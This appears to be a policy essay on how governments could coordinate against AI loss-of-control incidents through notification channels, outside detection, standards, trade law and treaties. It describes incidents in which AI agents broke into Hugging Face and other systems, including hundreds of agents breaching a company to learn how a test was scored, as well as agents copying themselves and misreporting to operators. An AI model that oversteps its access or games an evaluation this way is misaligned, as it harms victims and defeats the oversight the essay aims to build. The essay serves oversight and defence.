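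The convention applies when an accident has released, or may release, radioactive material across a border in a way that could matter for another state's radiological safety. The source state must notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the time, exact location and nature of the accident. It must then supply other available details, such as the likely cause, the quantity released, the weather and any protective measures. Every member names a contact point, and the IAEA's is available around the clock.

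The convention's most useful feature for AI is that it requires a state to give warning before anyone abroad has been hurt. But the source state decides whether an accident is significant enough to report, and it faces no penalty for failing to do so.

AI lacks several of the conditions that make the convention workable. Radiation can be measured from abroad, so a government that hides an accident expects its neighbours to find out, but a stray agent's commands may look like a human hacker's. A reactor's location and the wind give some indication of who is in danger, and there is no similar guide for an agent on the internet. Governments license their reactors and know where they are, but they may learn of an AI test only after it has gone wrong. Finally, no agency plays the IAEA's role for AI, and there is no settled scale for the severity of an AI incident.

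Governments could fix some of this cheaply by naming contact points, choosing a body to pass on warnings and agreeing on what a notice must contain. They would still depend on developers to report problems, so an AI convention would need every source state to require such reporting in its domestic law.

### Proposals and steps in 2026

In July, shortly before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposed a common definition of a critical AI incident and a reporting window of about 72 hours (*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, 2026). The definition could include theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception that bypasses safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control.

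The definition needs a minimum level of seriousness, because "behaviour outside intended limits" would cover an agent that renames the wrong file as well as the July breach. The article also says that reporting within 72 hours would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. EU aviation rules do use 72 hours, but the nuclear convention requires immediate notice, and the International Health Regulations give a state 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization once it has assessed an event as a possible international emergency.

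A 72-hour reporting window would not have sped up disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days after recognising the agents as its own. But Australia would have learned of the portal breach at least a week earlier, because OpenAI discovered it in August at the latest and told the government on 10 September.

In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. GCSP mentions an earlier plan, from May, for a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, but that plan addresses misuse. An incident channel is more relevant to loss of control, because a government whose networks are under attack from a rival's AI agent may wrongly assume that the rival sent it, which could be more dangerous than the attack itself.

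An AI channel needs both a direct link between governments and an agreement on when they must use it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

A channel between two governments also needs a way for each to check the other's claims. A government could order a cyberattack and then claim that it had lost control of an AI agent, so a government that really had lost control of one might not be believed. Logs that an outside body can examine would help, but each side would be reluctant to reveal how its most advanced systems work. The channel would also leave out other countries, such as Australia and Brazil.

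Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes a plan that more countries could join, with compatible incident classifications, common information fields, national points of contact, secure channels that build on existing cooperation, and cross-border exercises. These would supply much of what the nuclear convention has and AI lacks. Microsoft also wants governments to keep mandatory reporting of critical incidents, joint work to contain them, and protected sharing of near misses separate. That seems wise, because engineers may be less open about a near miss if they expect a fine.

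The exercises may be the most valuable part of the plan because they can reveal gaps in a contact list that looks complete, such as a number nobody answers at night. Microsoft has an interest in uniform rules across countries because it sells AI and cloud services, but victims would benefit from them too.

### Detection from outside the developer

Developers with a duty to report incidents can't report those they haven't noticed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that independently searches conversations with AI systems that users have shared publicly for scheming, deception and other worrying behaviour. According to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), the observatory has documented hundreds of incidents.

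Counts like this are hard to interpret because people are more likely to share dramatic conversations, and they can fake one or leave out the instructions that produced it. Several people may also share the same case. The total may rise just because more people use AI. If incidents doubled from 200 to 400 while shared conversations tripled, the rate per shared conversation would have fallen by a third. The method also misses what happens inside companies, which is where the July breach began.

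Bollinger and colleagues looked for other ways to detect a loss of control with open-source intelligence, meaning the analysis of publicly available information. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 kinds of observable trace. They give priority to three methods:

- collecting transcripts from users, as the Observatory does
- searching public records of internet addresses, security certificates and hosting for signs that a system has made unexpected connections or copied itself
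- comparing what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

As part of the second method, they would watch for traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. They call this the most reliable detection point now available. An agent that had moved to a stolen server would still have to contact such a provider whenever it needed the model. This works less well if the provider is also the developer that lost control. In July the models ran at OpenAI, which was best placed to see the traffic but had missed the problem. The method would also fail to detect an agent with its own copy of an open-weight model.

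The specialists thought the most reliable warning signs were an agent doing far more than its task requires and using great skill for a trivial purpose. The July breach fits both, since hundreds of agents broke into a company to learn how a test was scored. But a human hacker showing off might look the same. Bollinger and colleagues accept that nobody can detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone. Their adviser was from the think tank that runs the Observatory, so their praise for the Observatory's method isn't independent.

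They also wrote that nobody had tested their framework on a real incident because there were no confirmed ones. The paper is dated 23 June 2026, five days after an OpenAI agent entered the Australian portal and while other agents were using the German wiki. Outsiders found the wiki and RubyGems incidents only later, so the lack of confirmed incidents in June was partly a failure of detection. The paper rates activity in public code repositories as only a medium-value clue, but both incidents left traces on public sites, which suggests that such activity deserves more attention.

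Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body that is independent of developers and has long-term funding from outside the industry. It would still need data from cloud companies, because many of the best clues are private. They rate unexpected connections as hard to detect from public records but easy to detect with a regulator's access.

### Responding before anyone knows whose agent it is

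In their RAND report on emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues divide the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. An affected state may have to begin this response without knowing that an AI company is involved.

Hugging Face was in that position for five days after it announced the breach. Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that its chief executive suspected a leading AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated, but the company could not tell which one. Cameron points out that decisions about whom to notify, what to tell clients and whether insurance applies often depend on who the attacker is, yet a victim may have to make them before it finds out. He compares the case to a 2023 attack on a British IT provider that disrupted between 80 and 200 law firms. The firms had their own duties to notify people, but the provider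 held the facts they needed.

Governments should therefore let victims report an attack without naming the attacker. They could also make the attacker easier to find. The EU Code's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A national contact point could send all of them the times and network addresses of an attack and require each to check its logs within a day. Hugging Face could have started such a search by 16 July. OpenAI might then have recognised its agents two or three days earlier, if it had searched the right logs. Such a search would not find an agent that someone was running privately on an open-weight model.

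A victim also needs tools that work during an attack. When commercial models' safety filters blocked its requests, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Cameron notes that running the model on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the stolen credentials and other attack data inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model before they need it.

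*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) concludes that a US ban on Chinese models could have weakened an American company's defence. That is a fair warning, but Hugging Face needed a capable model without the filters, and an open-weight model from another country might also have worked. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to more capable models. This limits misuse, but a hospital in Brazil that had not applied beforehand could lose hours, and the company deciding on its application might be the one whose agent was attacking it. Governments could arrange this access in advance for their national cyber agencies, which could then help smaller victims.

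An affected government has some powers of its own. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the EU can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The threat matters to developers because few want to lose the European market. It is much less useful in the first hours of an incident, because a product ban would not stop an agent attacking from abroad. To stop the agent, European officials would need to be able to reach someone at the developer.

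## How a standard takes effect in more than one country

Companies in another country will follow a technical standard only if they have a reason to, such as a law, a contract or the wish to sell abroad. Suppose European officials want to require that any AI agent helping to run critical infrastructure halt within 60 seconds of an authorised person's command, and that its maker prove this in a drill. Several organisations would have to approve the rule before it had legal effect in Austria, and any of them could weaken it.

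### From draft to legal force in the EU

The European Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees, for a *harmonised standard*, written to support a particular EU law. If the request doesn't cover how quickly an AI system must stop, the standard probably won't either. Experts then write the text in a joint committee, JTC 21. Many of them work for companies that will have to follow the standard. Because the committee looks for consensus, a determined minority could get "within 60 seconds", which an inspector can measure, changed to "without undue delay", which is open to argument.

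National standards institutes then comment and vote on the draft during the enquiry stage. A formal vote normally follows. To speed up work on AI, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip that vote when the enquiry is positive and to deal with the comments in the next version, which they call "an exceptional and temporary measure". The first version could therefore take effect with a known flaw, even if, for example, a Slovenian engineer had commented that a drill held in calm conditions proves little about a real emergency.

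CEN and CENELEC's member institutes must adopt a finished European standard nationally "without any alteration", according to a notice on *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft the two bodies prepared for the AI Act. The members include the British, Swiss and Turkish institutes, so the text would also become a national standard in some countries outside the EU, though it would still be voluntary.

The standard gets its legal effect from the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials review each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submit it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a listed standard have a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume their systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise. A company may use another method, but it must show that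 the method is good enough. The Commission can refuse to list a standard, in which case the 60-second rule would only be advice.

Somebody must also check the product. For most high-risk systems, including those used in electricity supply, the AI Act lets the maker do this itself. The company that built the stop function could therefore also design and time the drill that tests it, unless a customer's contract required an outside tester.

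By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, had completed this process. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff have since updated, says the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The drafters missed that deadline. The note says they also missed an extended deadline of August 2025, although a presentation from the Council of the EU gives the new date as August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was about 41 months after the Commission's request.

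The stopping rule would fit better in the draft on human oversight, which reached German commenters in August 2026. EN 18286 took about a year to get from public comment to legal effect. At the same pace, the oversight draft would take effect around August 2027. That is only four months before the high-risk rules start to apply, so another round of comments could make it late.

### International standards and trade law

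A European standard isn't automatically recognised outside the EU, and the EU doesn't automatically recognise international ones. CEPA, a think tank, compares the European standard EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. The ISO certificate is a commercial credential that customers recognise worldwide, while the European standard gives companies the legal presumption of conformity. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both.

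Supporters of the 60-second rule would need to get it through ISO and IEC to make it international. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 40 countries voted, 11 could block it. Neither the United States nor China has a veto, so each would need ten other countries to vote with it to block the standard.

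World trade rules would then give governments a reason to use the standard. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments that regulate a product to base their rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. In 2002 Peru won a case under this agreement against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species although an international food standard allowed it for others.

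A country that required agents to stop within 60 seconds could therefore defend its rule easily if ISO had chosen the same limit. But a weak international standard could be worse than none. If ISO had chosen five minutes, a country that insisted on 60 seconds might have to justify the difference, while a country with no rule would have nothing to justify.

The agreement also applies only to goods, so it would cover an industrial controller with an AI agent inside. AI crosses borders most easily as a model that customers use over the internet, but such a model is probably a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are looser.

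Governments can also sign *mutual recognition agreements*, in which each accepts test results from the other's laboratories without changing its own rules. An Austrian laboratory could then certify that an agent meets an American time limit. The AI Act allows the EU to authorise foreign testing bodies under such agreements. For this to work, laboratories in both countries would have to get similar results when they test the same agent, and government institutes are still learning how to do that.

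### The EU Code of Practice

The EU has no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. According to the European Parliament's note, the Commission instead presents its Code of Practice as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. But the Code gives no presumption of conformity, so a developer can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but the Commission can still disagree.

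Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. Signing gives a developer a convenient way to show that it obeys the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another adequate way to show that it does.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the Code's commitments as lawyers interpret a statute, by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. That commitment requires developers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, one manager might own the risk that a stop function fails, while somebody else provides assurance by testing the function. The Code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

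### Government purchasing

A government can put a standard into its contracts without passing a law. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The order covers what models output rather than whether people can stop them, but an agency could write a 60-second limit into a contract in the same way.

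Such a clause might also help foreign customers, because a developer may find it cheaper to include the stop function in every copy of its product than to maintain two versions. Another order from the same month set up a programme to promote exports of American AI, and the government could make a tested stop function a condition of that support. Neither step would affect a company that sells nothing to the government and seeks no export support. A purchase contract would cover a supplier's internal tests only if it included them explicitly.

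### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. First, companies are to have internal controls during training and deployment, which should include ensuring that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks the controls. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks them. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

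The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date before anyone had tested whether it can stop an agent.

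Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor and what independence means. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's company sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right that an evaluator who helped design a control should not judge it. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and accept outside review of their work. A technical standard could supply those criteria. An auditor would have much less room to be generous when confirming that agents stop within 60 seconds than when deciding whether the controls "work".

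The accord's main advantage is that it covers training, where several of the 2026 incidents began. But the reports go to the companies' own boards, which is its main weakness for other countries. If an auditor found that an agent could reach foreign networks, the accord would not require anyone to tell the governments concerned.

### American and Chinese standards work

Brookings (2024) describes the American standards system as industry-led, the European one as co-regulation and the Chinese one as a "supervised dual-track". In China, the government issues some standards, and industry groups write others under state supervision.

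In February 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, began an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering their security, their identity and how well they work together. Identity may matter most for loss of control, because a victim that could tell whose agent was in its network would know whom to ask to shut it down. The initiative will presumably lead to voluntary standards, as is usual in the US.

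NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, also sees some models before release. It reached voluntary agreements with several developers in May, according to EY, a consultancy. In June Trump ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports. Early access could help the centre write realistic tests. But the centre may be losing some of its independence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. Other countries may hesitate to rely on the centre's test results if they think politics could affect them.

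China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from the standards committee TC260, deals with loss of control more directly. The first version, from 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The 2025 revision makes preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The framework is guidance and does not set a stopping time, but it gives drafters of Chinese standards an official reason to include one.

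The two countries could therefore plausibly agree on a narrow standard for stopping agents. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three groups that government institutes could form to help write international standards: the countries that signed a 2024 declaration on AI safety in Seoul, a group built around the United States and China, and one open to every country. The group built around the United States and China would cover most leading developers, so it seems the best place to start on loss of control, but other countries where an agent might do damage would have little say. Under WTO case law, a standard counts as international only if the body that adopts it is open to all WTO members, so a standard agreed between two governments would have to go through ISO or a similar body to benefit from the trade rules.

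### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger design, in which states would create an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions. Its inspectors would examine whether a country regulates its AI developers to an agreed minimum standard, while national regulators would deal directly with the companies. This division of work is meant to protect trade secrets and allow a quick response when a company breaks the rules.

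Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Eventually, a country might need to have such bans in its own law to be certified. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual enforcement problem, in which every government waits for another to act. The penalties would apply automatically, and states would have to cooperate to avoid them.

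These penalties could reverse the decision in the earlier example, where a government refused a $20 million safeguard that would save it only $10 million a year. If losing certification would also cost the country more than $10 million a year in trade, the government would do better to buy the safeguard, even if it didn't care about foreign victims.

Trade law has a precedent. In the 1990s the United States certified countries whose shrimp fleets protected sea turtles, and banned shrimp from the rest. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it expected other countries to copy its methods. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that allowed different methods with comparable results. A ban based on whether AI agents stop in time would therefore be easier to defend than one that required a particular stop button.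 The precedent is imperfect because the shrimp case relied on an exception for natural resources.

The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer can't see whether an uncertified model helped to design a car or write its software. A more serious problem is that the threat works only if members can do without the excluded country's AI. A group of small states that shut out American models might hurt themselves more than they would hurt the United States. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and expanding, but that group would need to include at least one of the two leading AI powers to have much effect.

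No such organisation existed by December 2026. The proposal called for a global summit to agree on milestones and for states to settle the structure within the following six months. Governments have held several AI summits since then without doing so.

### A framework convention

Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for the Canadian think tank CIGI, chose a form often used for environmental treaties, in which states first agree on broad aims in a framework convention and then add detailed protocols. Governments did this for the ozone layer with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

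The proposed protocol on public safety would sort AI into four tiers:

- Low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated regulation.
- Higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI.
- Nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

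The 60-second rule would fit well among the licence conditions in the second tier. The protocol could also create an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a way to settle disputes. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but it should eventually apply everywhere.

The convention would give affected states more of a say than Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, because it also covers who makes decisions on AI and who benefits from it. But countries would have to agree on which systems belong in which tier, which is difficult because risk and ability are hard to measure. The joint laboratory would also require rivals to share their most valuable technology.

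States have not adopted this convention either. The Council of Europe opened a treaty with a similar name for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The closest steps at the United Nations are its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Oweke hopes will build consensus for later agreements, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue can license a model or order a test.

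### Can standards do this job?

Drafting is slow. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, was due in August 2025, according to its entry, but reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026. The entry lists publication for January 2027. Developers have released several generations of models in that time.

How much a delay matters depends on what the standard requires. A list of dangerous abilities to test for, written in 2023, would have been outdated by July 2026, but a maximum stopping time would have been just as useful. This is a strong reason to begin with requirements that don't depend on capability. The Commission proposed reforms in October to make standardisation faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). If the standards bodies still fail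 to deliver, the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself. Hennessy warns in *European standardization in flux* that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards. That risk seems worth taking for a few urgent safety rules.

Companies' influence over standards is a harder problem. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) criticises EU legislators for leaving the details of the AI Act to standards organisations. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies gain even more influence when a standard is missing, because they then decide for themselves what a vague law requires, and courts may later judge them by their own documents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of fraud. A published standard for an acceptable error rate might have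 forced an earlier correction, but there was none.

Companies need to take part because they know how their systems work and which tests are feasible. The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a group in JTC 21 that tries to bring in other participants. This evidently hasn't been enough, since the European Ombudsman still wants the process to be more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

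Just Security proposes a better test, which is whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. A 60-second limit passes, but "appropriate human oversight" does not. The article recommends that lawyers and engineers draft rules together. That could make the wording less vague, but companies would still have reasons to prefer vague rules. How long people should have to put up with a runaway agent is a political question, so the best solution may be for a legislature or regulator to set the limit and for engineers, including those from companies, to write the method for measuring it.

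Developers never release some of their models. The AI Act has an exemption for testing before release, so a harmonised standard might not have applied to the prototype in the July breach. The other routes cover more of what happens inside a company, but they are weaker in other ways.

| Route | Who follows it | Does it cover internal tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Companies that want the legal presumption in the EU, wherever they are based | Mostly not |
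| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Yes, for models it covers |
| Government contract | Suppliers to that government | Only if the contract says so |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | Yes, but nobody can enforce it |

Standards can describe a safe internal test, but no law makes developers follow them. A source state could pass such a law without waiting for a treaty, and jurisdictional certification would give it a commercial reason to do so.

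No standard can fully solve the problem of states that do not adopt it. If a country refuses to regulate its developers, an AI agent developed there can still attack a hospital in Brazil. However, most of that country's developers will want customers abroad and will have to meet those customers' standards. Brazil can also require its own hospitals and cloud companies to limit what any intruder can reach. This would reduce the damage but would not help Brazil stop the agent.

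The last problem is that standards can conflict, as Oweke warns. Countries have taken very different approaches. Singapore mostly uses voluntary frameworks, for example, while Brazil's legislature is considering a binding, risk-based law. When harm crosses a border, the governments involved may have no shared rules on who is responsible.

When countries' technical requirements differ, a company can usually meet them all by spending more. If one country allows 60 seconds to stop an agent and another allows 30, the company can build for 30. But suppose Austria required the grid agent to freeze within 60 seconds, while Slovenia required it to spend up to five minutes handing over to an engineer before stopping. Freezing at once could leave a Slovenian power line out of service with nobody in charge of it, while a full five-minute handover would give a misbehaving agent four extra minutes. Neither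 rule is stricter, so the company can't satisfy both by building to one of them. The two regulators would have to agree on a single procedure for systems that serve both countries, and test it in a joint drill.
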